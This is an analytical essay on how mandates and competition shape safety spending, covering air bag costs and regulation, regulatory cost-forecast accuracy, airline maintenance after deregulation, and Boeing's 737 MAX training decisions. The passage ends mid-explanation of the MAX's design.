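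Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, find that carmakers supplied air bags because buyers were willing to pay for them, and became more willing as news of real crashes spread through the media and friends. Consistent with this, the share of surveyed consumers willing to pay $500 for an air bag rose from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992. Most carmakers also switched to air bags before the 1991 law took effect, though they could have kept using cheaper automatic belts until then.

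But the legal threat came first. Under the 1984 rule, buyers could no longer choose a new car with only ordinary belts, so those who paid for an air bag in 1990 may have done so partly to avoid an automatic belt. By NHTSA's estimates, a driver's air bag cost $220, only $180 more than the automatic belts a carmaker might otherwise have had to fit. The news stories that persuaded buyers also depended on many cars with air bags being on the road, and Chrysler's response to the rule helped increase their number.

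The rule seems to have brought air bags into mass production, and buyers then preferred them to the cheaper way of complying. Without the rule, air bags would probably have spread from luxury cars anyway, but later.

Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner used used-car data to measure what buyers would pay for air bags. They compared otherwise similar cars of the same model built just before and just after air bags became standard. They estimated that a driver's air bag prevented about 20 deaths a year per million vehicles. It added $2,000 to $8,000 (in 2010 dollars) to a car's price in 1991, but this premium fell each year and was negative by the early 2000s.

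They attribute the fall to growing supply. When air bags were rare, only the keenest buyers got them, and the price reflected what those buyers would pay. As air bags became common, the price came to reflect what less keen buyers would pay. In the published version, *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015) conclude that the median buyer valued each life saved at $9 million to $11 million. Over ten years, a driver's air bag would prevent about one death per 5,000 cars, so at $10 million a life it would be worth $2,000 to that buyer, well above what it cost to install, even after adjusting for inflation. But a sizable share of buyers would have paid to avoid an air bag, probably because they distrusted it, and the mandate required them to have one anyway.

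The price estimates are uncertain. The price data begin in 1993, so the 1991 figure is an extrapolation. The method also assumes that demand stayed constant, but Mannering and Winston found that it was rising, and it may have fallen later. In a 1997 survey, 26% of people said they liked air bags less than they had three years earlier, and about 19% said they liked them more.

NHTSA predicted in 1977 that passive restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1998 it expected air bags to save 3,200 lives a year once every car and light truck had them. It had lowered its estimate of how well air bags worked, and many more people were wearing seat belts. The delay probably led to the most deaths in the years when few people wore seat belts.

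### Whether air bags made drivers careless

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tested Peltzman's theory on individual drivers. They combined a survey of 1,307 drivers in Washington State with the state's accident records from 1992 to 1996. They modeled the choice of car and the risk of an accident together because cautious people were more likely to buy air bags. They found that air bags had no statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had used the extra protection to travel faster.

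The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Only 16 accidents in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that air bags cut the chance of such an accident by 20%, but the margin of error runs from a cut of about 70% to an increase of about 30%. That range includes both no benefit and the 40% cut that NHTSA's engineers thought possible. The study also did not measure how fast anyone drove.

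Rohlfs and colleagues had far more data and found a clear fall in driver deaths. Before adjustment for other differences, the rate fell from about 127 per million vehicles a year without air bags to 106 with them. In a preliminary check, they found no sign that drivers with air bags caused more deaths in other vehicles.

### Deaths from air bags and the redesign

By June 1998 NHTSA had confirmed that air bags had killed 105 people: 61 children, 40 drivers and 4 adult passengers. It estimated that air bags had saved about 3,148 lives. Most of the victims were too close to the bag when it inflated. Thirteen were infants in rear-facing seats, which put a baby's head next to the bag. Short drivers who sat within 10 inches of the bag were also at risk, even if they wore a seat belt.

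One of NHTSA's tests contributed to the problem. It required carmakers to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a rigid barrier. An air bag that inflated hard enough to do this could kill a child. Ford's 1969 tests had already shown the danger, but NHTSA did not require tests with smaller dummies.

In March 1997 NHTSA temporarily allowed a gentler test so carmakers could reduce the force of the bags. Early data from 115 crashes suggested that this had almost eliminated deaths of short women in minor accidents. Later that year NHTSA let some owners at particular risk have an on-off switch installed. In 1998 it proposed tests with dummies of a small woman, an infant and children aged three and six. A car could pass by detecting a child and turning the bag off, or by inflating the bag gently enough. NHTSA planned to phase in these requirements by September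 2005.

The Mercatus Center argued that informed buyers should decide for themselves, since they bear both the cost and the risk. This argument is reasonable for an adult who drives alone but weaker for children, who made up most of the dead and could not choose the car or whether the air bag was switched on.

### Takata's cheaper inflators

Carmakers could still save money after air bags became mandatory by buying cheaper ones. *Takata's road to a deadly crisis* (Tabuchi) reports that in the late 1990s GM asked its supplier Autoliv to match the price of a Japanese rival, Takata, or risk losing the business. Takata's inflators were as much as 30% cheaper per module, which could save several dollars per air bag, according to *The quest to save a few dollars per air bag led to* (Anchorage Daily News, 2016).

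Takata used ammonium nitrate, a volatile propellant. When Autoliv's scientists tested one of Takata's inflators, it blew apart into shrapnel. According to Autoblog (2016), they said Autoliv had warned GM, which bought from Takata anyway. The account comes mainly from people who had worked for a competitor, and GM declined to comment. But by 2016 Takata's air bags had killed at least 14 people and injured more than 100, leading to the largest car recall in history, according to Jalopnik's *Automakers Used Dangerous Takata Airbags To Save A Few Bucks Despite Warnings*.

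Buyers could not see which inflator was in their car. Federal crash tests did not reveal the risk, because they used new cars and Takata's propellant became dangerous as it aged. Carmakers could therefore compete on the price of a required part without customers noticing a difference in safety.

### From rules to recalls

A recall like Takata's comes after a dangerous product is on the road. Mashaw and Harfst argue in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that American courts pushed NHTSA toward recalls. Carmakers could challenge a new safety standard before it took effect, and NHTSA lost several important cases. Judges were much more willing to support recalls of defective cars. By the mid-1980s NHTSA had largely stopped writing major new rules.

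When rulemaking revived around 2000, NHTSA mostly required technologies that carmakers were already installing or planning to install. This avoided lawsuits, but many of those features might have spread without a rule. Mashaw and Harfst think people probably died because NHTSA waited for the industry in this way on air bags. They also find no evidence that recalls have made driving safer overall, even though in some years NHTSA has recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new.

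*State Farm* only partly fits this argument, since that lawsuit saved a safety rule. But the Court insisted on detailed reasons, which also gave carmakers grounds for challenging future rules. Congress and successive administrations blocked rules too, as with the ignition interlock and the 1981 repeal.

Cary Coglianese told a Senate hearing in 2013 that the data did not support claims of a slowdown in rulemaking and a surge in recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counts of rules don't show the change in what the rules do, because a rule that forces carmakers to develop the air bag counts the same as one that requires a device nearly every new car already has.

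## Compliance costs before and after a mandate

Carmakers had an incentive to give high estimates of what air bags would cost, and companies facing other mandates have the same incentive. An agency that wants a rule has a reason to predict a low cost. Comparing estimates made before a rule with costs measured afterwards would show which were accurate, but few people make the comparison. For *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) searched the literature and consulted more than 50 experts, but found only 25 rules with both a regulator's forecast and a detailed estimate made afterwards.

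Most of the rules were American environmental or workplace regulations. The table compares the regulators' forecasts with the later estimates. A forecast generally counted as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it.

| What the regulator forecast | Too high | Too low | Accurate | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution or exposure removed | 9 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Cost per unit removed | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
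| Total cost | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The paper's abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, but its rule-by-rule results show two. Six is the number for cost per unit.

Regulators overestimated compliance costs more often than they underestimated them, but not at every agency. OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) together overestimated the cost per unit of six rules and underestimated that of six others. State and foreign agencies overestimated it for six of their seven rules. Eight of the 25 rules used fees or tradable permits, and agencies overestimated the cost per unit of seven of those. Economists like to study rules that use fees or permits, so the sample may contain too many overestimates.

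### When a low total means less safety

The total cost of a rule is the unit cost multiplied by the number of plants, cars or tons of pollution it affects, so an error in either number can make the total wrong.

Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each on a safety system, for a total of $20 million. The system actually costs $250,000, and only 60 plants install it, so people near the other 40 are no safer than before. The industry spends $15 million, which means the forecast total was a third too high even though the forecast for each plant was too low.

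After OSHA issued its 1976 rule on emissions from coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, companies also spent far less than the agency had predicted, mainly because many did not fully comply. OSHA expected companies to meet its 1978 lead standard by installing equipment to clean the air. They relied on respirators and hygiene instead, which kept the total cost down, but in 1994 lead levels were still above the legal limit.

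A low total compliance cost is more encouraging when the danger was smaller than the regulator thought. OSHA overestimated how much asbestos workers were breathing before its 1972 rule, so there was less to remove than it had expected. Sometimes an industry also achieves the full benefit for less money than predicted. Makers of vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, met OSHA's limit at 20 to 25% of the predicted direct cost. A new process that stripped the gas out of the resin reached the market within a year of the rule.

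An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that agencies exaggerate benefits and understate costs. Its examples support its claim about benefits better than its claim about costs. For instance, OSHA expected a scaffolding rule to prevent about 42 deaths, but deaths fell by only four between 1996 and 2002. Richard Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) made 34 comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

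### Whether the forecasts are biased

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, accepts that most cost forecasts turn out too high but argues that this does not prove bias. A forecasting method is unbiased if its errors cancel out over many rules, and a few large underestimates can offset many small overestimates.

Suppose an agency predicts that each of four rules will cost $100 million. Three of them cost $50 million each and the fourth costs $250 million. The agency overestimated the cost of three rules, but its forecasts were right on average, because it predicted $400 million in total and firms spent $400 million. The ratios of predicted to actual cost are 2, 2, 2 and 0.4, which average 1.6. Averaging the ratios makes it look as if the agency exaggerates costs by 60%, because a ratio can rise without limit when a rule costs less than predicted but can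 only fall toward zero when a rule costs more.

Compliance costs may well follow this lopsided pattern. If the cost per unit and the number of affected firms are both uncertain, both will occasionally be high, and multiplying them will give a very large total cost.

Simpson tested for bias by fitting a straight line to the predicted and actual costs of 18 rules. Unbiased forecasts should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. He found a slope of 0.948 and an intercept of −0.092, both within the margin of error of those values. But he used whatever rules had suitable figures, and only one came from the EPA. The journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), warns against treating the result as strong evidence that forecasts are unbiased.

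His data show more clearly that individual forecasts are unreliable. One was about a fifth of the later cost, and another was 11 times the later cost.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) looks for the sources of such errors in 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way than the EPA had expected. Regulators often have to show that firms can meet a rule with existing technology, so they estimate the cost of equipment already on the market. Firms buy that equipment only if they find nothing cheaper. Firms also have more reason to point out a forecast that is too low than one that is too high. On the other hand, agencies often leave out short-term adjustment costs, which makes their forecasts too low. Only a few of the 28 studies address a rule's total cost.

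### The price of an air bag

*Regulatory Policy* compares NHTSA with the EPA and finds that NHTSA regularly reviews its rules after they take effect, while the EPA rarely does. Measurements of compliance costs are therefore better for car safety rules than for environmental rules.

NHTSA's contractors take apart a sample of vehicles, weigh each component, and identify its materials and how it was made. They then estimate the cost of the materials, labor, tooling and other direct expenses. As Simons explains, NHTSA multiplies the result by 1.51 to cover the manufacturer's fixed costs and the markups of manufacturer and dealer. A part with direct costs of $100 would add $151 to the price of a car. This figure is an estimate, since the contractors do not see the carmaker's accounts.

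*Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) compiles air bag cost estimates from 1976 to 1982. In 2002 dollars, the car industry's estimates averaged $1,032, while those from NHTSA, insurers and others averaged $474. The estimates covered different systems and production volumes, so the averages are only roughly comparable.

Later studies of dismantled Ford cars give clearer evidence. The table shows what a driver's air bag cost the buyer, in 2002 dollars.

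| Car | Date of study | Production volume | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Tempo | 1988 | 25,000 | $1,233 |
| Ford Tempo | 1988 | 350,000 | $391 |
| Ford Crown Victoria | 1992 | 300,000 | $251 |
| Ford Taurus | 2000 | 250,000 | $180 |

GAO's *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992) compared NHTSA's $220 estimate for a driver's air bag with the industry's figure of about $500. In 1988 dollars, the Ford Tempo's air bag cost $258 at high volume and $815 at low volume. NHTSA's estimate was therefore about right for mass production, while the industry's was nearly double the high-volume cost. But for a carmaker that expected to sell only 25,000 air bags, even $500 would have been too low. Ford sold 13,471 cars with air bags in the 1988 model year.

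Automakers and NHTSA also used different markups. According to a 1979 government memo that Abeles and colleagues obtained, GM and Ford set the price to the buyer at 2.6 to 2.8 times the manufacturing cost in several estimates. NHTSA's usual markup was about 2. In one estimate, Ford marked up a manufacturing cost of $213 to a price of $575. With NHTSA's markup, the price would have been about $426.

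NHTSA made larger errors about the benefits of air bags than about their costs. *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham, 2002) found that air bags were a reasonable investment but gave less safety for the money than the 1984 forecast implied. The forecast overestimated how effective air bags would be and how many people would be killed or injured without them, and it underestimated seat belt use.

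### Why the cost fell

The two Tempo figures are for the same design, but the cost per car fell by about two-thirds when Ford could spread tooling and engineering costs over 350,000 cars instead of 25,000.

Learning depends on how many units a manufacturer has ever made, not how many it makes in a year. Workers become faster, and engineers find ways to waste less material. The usual formula is

Y = AX^b,

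where Y is the cost of the latest unit, X is the number made so far, A is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number that sets how fast the cost falls. Abeles and colleagues estimated b at about −0.2 for air bags, which means that the cost falls by about 13% each time total production doubles. They had few data points and could not separate learning from scale or better designs, so learning alone probably had a smaller effect.

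Suppose A is $4,000 for a new safety feature and b is −0.2. The 100,000th unit costs $400, the 200,000th $348 and the 400,000th $303. The cost falls to $200 at 3.2 million units.

Redesign made air bags cheaper too. In 1990, most systems used three or four electromechanical crash sensors, but by 1998, half used a single electronic sensor. Suppliers also developed cheaper inflators.

Competition between suppliers put further downward pressure on prices. Autoliv, which had 29% of the world market, told investors in its report for 2000 that it expected air bag prices to keep falling because carmakers had strong bargaining power. A representative of Takata told Abeles and colleagues that the cost of the bag, inflator and cover had fallen from over $200 to less than $50 in fifteen years, partly because of improved inflators. Some savings made air bags less safe, as the recall of Takata's inflators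 showed.

Regulators can also reduce compliance costs by weakening a rule before it takes effect. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of twelve rules in which regulators made cost-saving changes to all twelve during drafting. Agencies do not always update their forecasts after such changes, so firms may appear to have found a cheaper way to comply when they actually had less to do.

Delay can also lower costs by giving firms time to find alternatives. From 1991, a new coolant replaced ozone-destroying chemicals in most new American car air conditioners, but in 1986 there was no commercial way to make it. An immediate ban might have cost nearly as much as the early forecasts implied.

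### Rules that cost more than forecast

In the 1980s NHTSA required a third brake light, mounted high in the center of the car's rear. It cost about twice as much as the agency had predicted, according to Harrington and colleagues. Even so, the light was cheap, at $9.12 on a 2019 car by Simons's estimate. The stronger roofs that NHTSA required in 2009 also cost more than the agency had forecast.

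The EPA's 1992 program for inspecting vehicle emissions was a more serious failure. The agency slightly underestimated the cost of repairs and greatly overestimated how much pollution they would prevent, so the cost per ton of pollution avoided was far higher than expected. States had years longer than planned to prepare, but the cost per ton still exceeded the estimate.

New technology may also fail to arrive. When OSHA wrote its lead standard, it expected smelters to adopt cleaner processes. The only American smelter that used one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process was still not ready in the 1990s.

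### Refusing a feature because of its estimated cost

Suppose a carmaker could sell the feature from the learning example for $300. It would lose money on each car until it had built about 420,000, by which point its losses would total about $32 million. It would then profit on each car and recover its losses by the time it had built about 1.29 million. At 250,000 cars a year, that would take about five years, or longer counting interest.

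A manager who rejects a safety feature because the 100,000th unit costs $400 is ignoring the profits from later units, when the cost has fallen. Waiting may still be the better choice if suppliers sell the same part to every carmaker, because a company that waits can buy it at the lower price after a rival has paid for the early, expensive units. But if every company waits, nobody builds those early units and the cost stays high.

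A mandate can break this deadlock. Americans bought roughly 10 million new cars in the 1988 model year, so an industry that fitted the feature to every car and shared what it learned would build 1.29 million units in about seven weeks. It would probably take longer in practice, because carmakers need time to redesign their cars and suppliers need time to build factories.

The case for going first also depends on how quickly costs fall, which nobody knows in advance. If each doubling of production cut the cost by 5% instead of 13%, the feature would still cost $400 at 100,000 units but would not fall to $300 until the carmaker had built almost 5 million. A carmaker that expected costs to fall this slowly would have good reason not to go first.

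## Competition and recurring spending: airline maintenance after 1978

Aircraft maintenance is a recurring cost, unlike an air bag, and an airline that needs cash can save money immediately by postponing an overhaul. In 1978 Congress let American airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to enforce its safety rules. The airlines' record since then shows how price competition affects recurring safety spending when a mandate is already in place.

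Critics of deregulation feared that airlines would cut maintenance to lower fares. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, defended deregulation but accepted that the fear was reasonable. Airlines may have done more maintenance before 1978 than the FAA required, and competition could force them to cut back to the minimum. They could also break the rules and hope that inspectors would not notice, or persuade the FAA to approve less frequent maintenance.

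### The accident record

Accident data from the first decade after deregulation were reassuring. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, fitted a trend to accidents per million departures from 1955 to 1977 and extended it past deregulation. Accident rates stayed close to the trend, though slightly above it from 1987 to 1990. She also cites a study of accident causes by Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, the established airlines' accident rate fell by 54%, while their rate of accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%. Equipment failures therefore began a smaller share of accidents, whereas widespread neglect of maintenance should have increased that share.

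Later data are less favorable. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, compared the record up to 1996 with the trend from 1960 to 1978. Passenger deaths per mile followed the trend until five very deadly crashes between 1994 and 1996. But accidents per departure stopped falling around 1980 and rose well above the trend. Deaths per mile had kept falling partly because most of the risk comes during takeoff and landing, and the average journey grew from 825 to 990 miles.

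Savage attributes the stall to technology. In 1996 airlines still relied on the Boeing 727s and DC-9s they had flown in 1980, and air traffic control had hardly changed. He thinks it is implausible to blame deregulation for that. Nobody can observe how safe flying would have become under continued regulation, so the industry totals cannot show whether deregulation affected safety.

### Longer gaps between engine overhauls

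An airline can do less maintenance without making its aircraft more dangerous if it was doing too much before. Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, studied engine histories from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney. After deregulation, airlines ran their engines significantly longer between major overhauls, but the engines did not shut down in flight more often.

Kennet (1994), in *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance (replication data)*, modeled an airline that weighs the cost of an overhaul against the cost and risk of running the engine longer. The model fitted the histories of 42 engines after deregulation but not before it. Airlines may have paid less attention to this trade-off when they could not compete on fares.

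The sample is small, and engines are a favorable case. They shut down often enough for an airline to discover that it is waiting too long between overhauls, and each shutdown immediately costs the airline money.

Pilots were more worried. In a 1986 survey by their union, which Savage describes, about half said their aircraft had too many parts with overdue maintenance, and one in ten said they were frequently pressured to fly with more equipment out of order than the rules allowed. The union was not a neutral source, but Moses and Savage found that pilots at loss-making airlines were especially likely to report that maintenance had declined. Those pilots may have been more negative about their employers in general, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

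### Profits and accidents

In her 1990 study, Rose tested whether less profitable airlines had more accidents. She used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and counted any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. She measured profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses, and used the previous year's figure because an accident can itself reduce profits.

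The airlines averaged only about 1.3 accidents a year, so Rose used a Poisson model, a standard method for counts of rare events. In simplified form, it is

expected accidents = departures × exp(k − 0.969m),

where m is the previous year's margin, written as a fraction, and k combines the other influences she allowed for, such as flight length, the airline's experience and the year. Rose calculated that a margin 7.6 percentage points higher goes with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, and the usual 95% margin of error just includes zero.

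Good managers could make their airlines both more profitable and safer, which would produce this pattern even if money had no effect on safety. Rose therefore also compared each airline with its own long-run average, which removes the effect of any lasting differences in management. The estimated link between profits and safety became stronger and more precise. The same airline tended to have more accidents after its less profitable years.

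The table shows how this link varied with an airline's size. It also includes Rose's results for incidents (hazards that did not end in serious harm) at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each figure is the approximate change associated with a margin one percentage point higher.

| Size of airline | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −2.8% | −4.2% |
| Medium | −1.8% | −2.7% |
| Large | −0.7% (not clearly different from zero) | +0.7% |

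Large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or the FAA may watch them more closely. The incident figures depend on what airlines choose to report. But if struggling airlines hid more incidents, the true link between financial trouble and incidents at small airlines would be stronger than the table shows.

Savage points out that three-quarters of Rose's accident data come from before deregulation. Profitable airlines may have had fewer accidents in the 1960s and 1970s because they could afford safer jets sooner. This would not easily explain the incident results, which all come from the 1980s.

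A larger study, *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024), also found that profitable airlines had fewer accidents. It covered 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. Airlines with well-qualified directors and stable leadership had fewer accidents too, which suggests that management matters as well as money.

### What a crash costs the airline

An airline might maintain its aircraft well for fear of losing customers after a crash. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash but not lost demand, so Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, looked for a drop in demand after crashes. They found little or no drop before deregulation and only weak signs of one after the just 13 crashes they studied from the deregulated period.

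Investors reacted mildly too. According to Rose's 1991 survey, which covered 62 fatal crashes with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. If a crash kills 100 people and each life is valued at an illustrative $3 million, the loss of life alone is $300 million, 25 times what the shareholders lost.

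Airlines lost more market value after a crash when the pilots were at fault. Rose cites a study by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney that estimated the loss in those cases at $22 million to $31 million, with higher insurance premiums accounting for a third to a half of it. Even so, most of the harm from a crash did not show up in the airline's share price.

### False records at Eastern and ValuJet's contractor

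FAA inspectors cannot watch every repair, so they rely heavily on maintenance records. In 1990 a federal grand jury indicted Eastern Air Lines on charges of falsifying such records, and the airline later pleaded guilty. Savage reports that Eastern had been in severe financial difficulty in the early 1980s. Rose classed it as one of six large airlines. Her finding of no clear link among large airlines is an average, so it does not show that every large airline kept up its maintenance when money was short.

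False records also played a part in the crash of ValuJet flight 592. The low-fare airline used a contractor, SabreTech, for heavy maintenance. SabreTech's mechanics removed old oxygen generators, canisters that become very hot when they go off, from three ValuJet aircraft. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the work card called for safety caps on the canisters and nobody fitted them, but mechanics signed to say the work was complete, and so did an inspector who knew that the canisters needed caps.

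SabreTech then sent the canisters as cargo on flight 592, which left Miami on May 11, 1996. The canisters started a fire, and all 110 people on board died.

The NTSB blamed SabreTech for its handling of the canisters and ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractor. It also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The NTSB had recommended both in 1988, after an earlier fire, but the FAA decided they would cost more than they were worth.

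Using a contractor also made it easier for each company to blame the other. ValuJet blamed SabreTech in court, and SabreTech replied that ValuJet had given it no specific instructions for disposing of the canisters, according to CNNMoney (1997). The FAA had also assigned the two companies to different inspectors. Its maintenance inspector for ValuJet visited SabreTech's Miami site once, for about three hours. The inspector responsible for SabreTech had 30 other companies and repair stations to oversee.

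The crash shows that an airline can move maintenance to a place where neither it nor the FAA properly checks the work, though one crash is not enough to establish whether contractors generally do worse work than an airline's own mechanics. After the crash, the FAA told its offices to inspect airlines' main contractors, but officials told the NTSB that this meant a single visit. The NTSB wanted contractors to receive the same scrutiny as airlines' own workshops.

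Lack of money does not explain ValuJet's failures. Its president, Lewis Jordan, told Walker of Flightglobal that it had been "profitable from day one". But ValuJet had grown quickly, and the FAA had not assigned enough inspectors to keep up. Savage found that new airlines had 7.6 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures from 1991 to 1995, compared with 5.1 at established airlines. An earlier study of the years 1982 to 1985 found no such gap and offered some evidence that new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance.

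### Alaska Airlines' inspection intervals

On January 31, 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board. A jackscrew in the tail of the MD-83 jet had failed. This threaded rod turns inside a nut to set the angle of the horizontal stabilizer, which helps control whether the nose points up or down. The nut's threads had worn away because mechanics had not greased the assembly enough, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003).

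In 1987 Alaska greased its jackscrews every 500 flight hours. It extended the interval to 1,000 hours in 1988, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it switched to greasing them every eight months, which was about 2,550 hours at the rate it was then flying. With no limit on hours, the jackscrews would wear more between greasings whenever the airline flew its aircraft more.

Alaska also checked the jackscrew for wear less often. The interval rose from 5,000 flight hours in 1985 to about 9,550 in 1996, although the manufacturer recommended no more than 7,200. The FAA approved the 1996 change after Alaska submitted the maintenance histories of five aircraft, without a separate analysis of the jackscrew. The aircraft that crashed had flown nearly 9,000 hours since its last jackscrew check. At the manufacturer's interval, mechanics would have checked the jackscrew again before the crash.

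Cost-cutting at Alaska cannot be the whole explanation. The manufacturer had extended its recommended greasing interval from 600–900 hours to 3,600 without consulting its design engineers, and Alaska was greasing its jackscrews more often than the manufacturer advised. Many other airlines greased theirs even more often, and Alaska defended its interval by citing "demonstrated reliability", according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000).

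When failures are very rare, a clean record is poor evidence that a maintenance interval is safe. Suppose a longer interval gives each aircraft a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal failure each year. An airline with 30 such aircraft has a 97% chance of getting through one year without a fatal failure, and a 74% chance of getting through ten. It could extend the interval several times before learning that the interval was too long. Signs of trouble appeared much earlier in the engines Kennet studied.

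The NTSB concluded that the FAA's surveillance of Alaska Airlines had been deficient for at least several years, according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002). After the crash, the FAA required airlines to grease these jackscrews every 650 hours and check them for wear every 2,000 hours.

### How a good average can hide weak airlines

Financial pressure can make some airlines less safe without visibly changing the industry's safety record. Savage estimated that airlines recently in bankruptcy flew about 12% of large carriers' departures in the mid-1990s. He assumed that their margins were far below average, which by Rose's estimate would mean 14.8% more accidents. That would raise large carriers' overall accident rate by less than 2%, too little to notice among normal yearly swings. Savage estimated that the increase would mean about 2.5 extra deaths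 a year.

He estimated that deregulation caused a total of 9 to 12 extra deaths a year, mostly because small commuter aircraft replaced jets on some routes. But he also estimated that it saved 200 to 300 lives a year by leading people to fly instead of drive.

A failing airline may also still have experienced mechanics and aircraft that it maintained well in better years. It can benefit from that earlier spending for a while, and may close before its cuts cause any accidents. Savage thinks the United States was lucky that no airline about to close had a major fatal crash in the early 1980s.

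Enforcement was weakest in those years. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The FAA admitted that it had left most routine inspections undone while it licensed new airlines. More maintenance was also taking place at smaller airlines, where Rose found the strongest link between profits and safety. *The Impact of Deregulation on the Employment and Wages of Airline Mechanics* estimates that deregulation moved 5,000 to 7,000 maintenance jobs from the older major airlines to smaller ones.

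Rose suggested that the FAA could use her results to decide where to send extra inspectors. More of them would then go to small airlines that were losing money, but the FAA would not have chosen ValuJet on profits alone, because it was profitable.

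## Avoiding a safety cost to match a rival: the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines decide how well to maintain their aircraft, but they depend on the manufacturer for a safe design. In 2011 competition from the European manufacturer Airbus led Boeing to update its 737 instead of replacing it. Boeing then sold the new version, the 737 MAX, on the promise that pilots would need little extra training. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

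Most of the evidence about Boeing's decisions comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it without Republican staff, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*, and they judged both Boeing and the FAA harshly. But they had about 600,000 pages of records, and their most important findings about cost and training are based on Boeing's emails, minutes and presentations.

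### Why Boeing updated the 737

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably do better to bring out a new small aircraft toward the end of the decade.

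That spring the chief executive of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but it was about to order hundreds from Airbus unless Boeing could soon offer something similar. In July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, half of them A320neos, and committed to 200 Boeing 737s, including 100 with new engines. Boeing launched the 737 MAX the next month, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

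An industry analyst estimated in 2011 that new engines for the 737 would cost Boeing about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion. Boeing was also losing money on its 787 and needed a profitable aircraft. The MAX became Boeing's fastest-selling jet, with more than 3,600 orders by the time the FAA certified it in March 2017. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each one.

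Airbus had also just put new engines on an old design, and doing so is not unsafe in itself. Safety rules gave Boeing another reason to keep the 737. The FAA generally requires a heavily changed aircraft to meet current standards, but the manufacturer can ask for exceptions, for example if compliance would be impractical. A completely new aircraft has no earlier certificate to rely on. Stricter standards for new designs can therefore make it more attractive to keep updating an old one.

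### The training promise

The FAA has five levels of training for pilots who move between versions of an aircraft. Level A requires only reading about the differences, Level B allows lectures or a computer course, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737, the Next Generation (NG), to need no more than Level B.

Under its December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest used every option. In the model of a firm's choice described earlier, w was negative because extra training would have lowered the price the buyer paid, even though it would have benefited passengers and crew.

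In July 2014 Boeing said publicly that NG pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA provisionally agreed only in August 2016, when it approved a computer course that it expected to take about two hours. The next month Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their work on the training. When some foreign airlines asked about simulator training in 2017, the 737's chief technical pilot argued against it and talked at least one of them out of it. He later told a colleague that he had saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money.

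Keeping the two versions alike can also improve safety, because pilots who switch between them have fewer differences to remember. But the training goal gave Boeing a reason to leave out useful equipment and to play down differences that pilots needed to know.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low to the ground, so the MAX's larger engines did not fit where the old ones had been, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to rise when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Pilots also felt the control column slacken, when it should have responded smoothly, during a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test.

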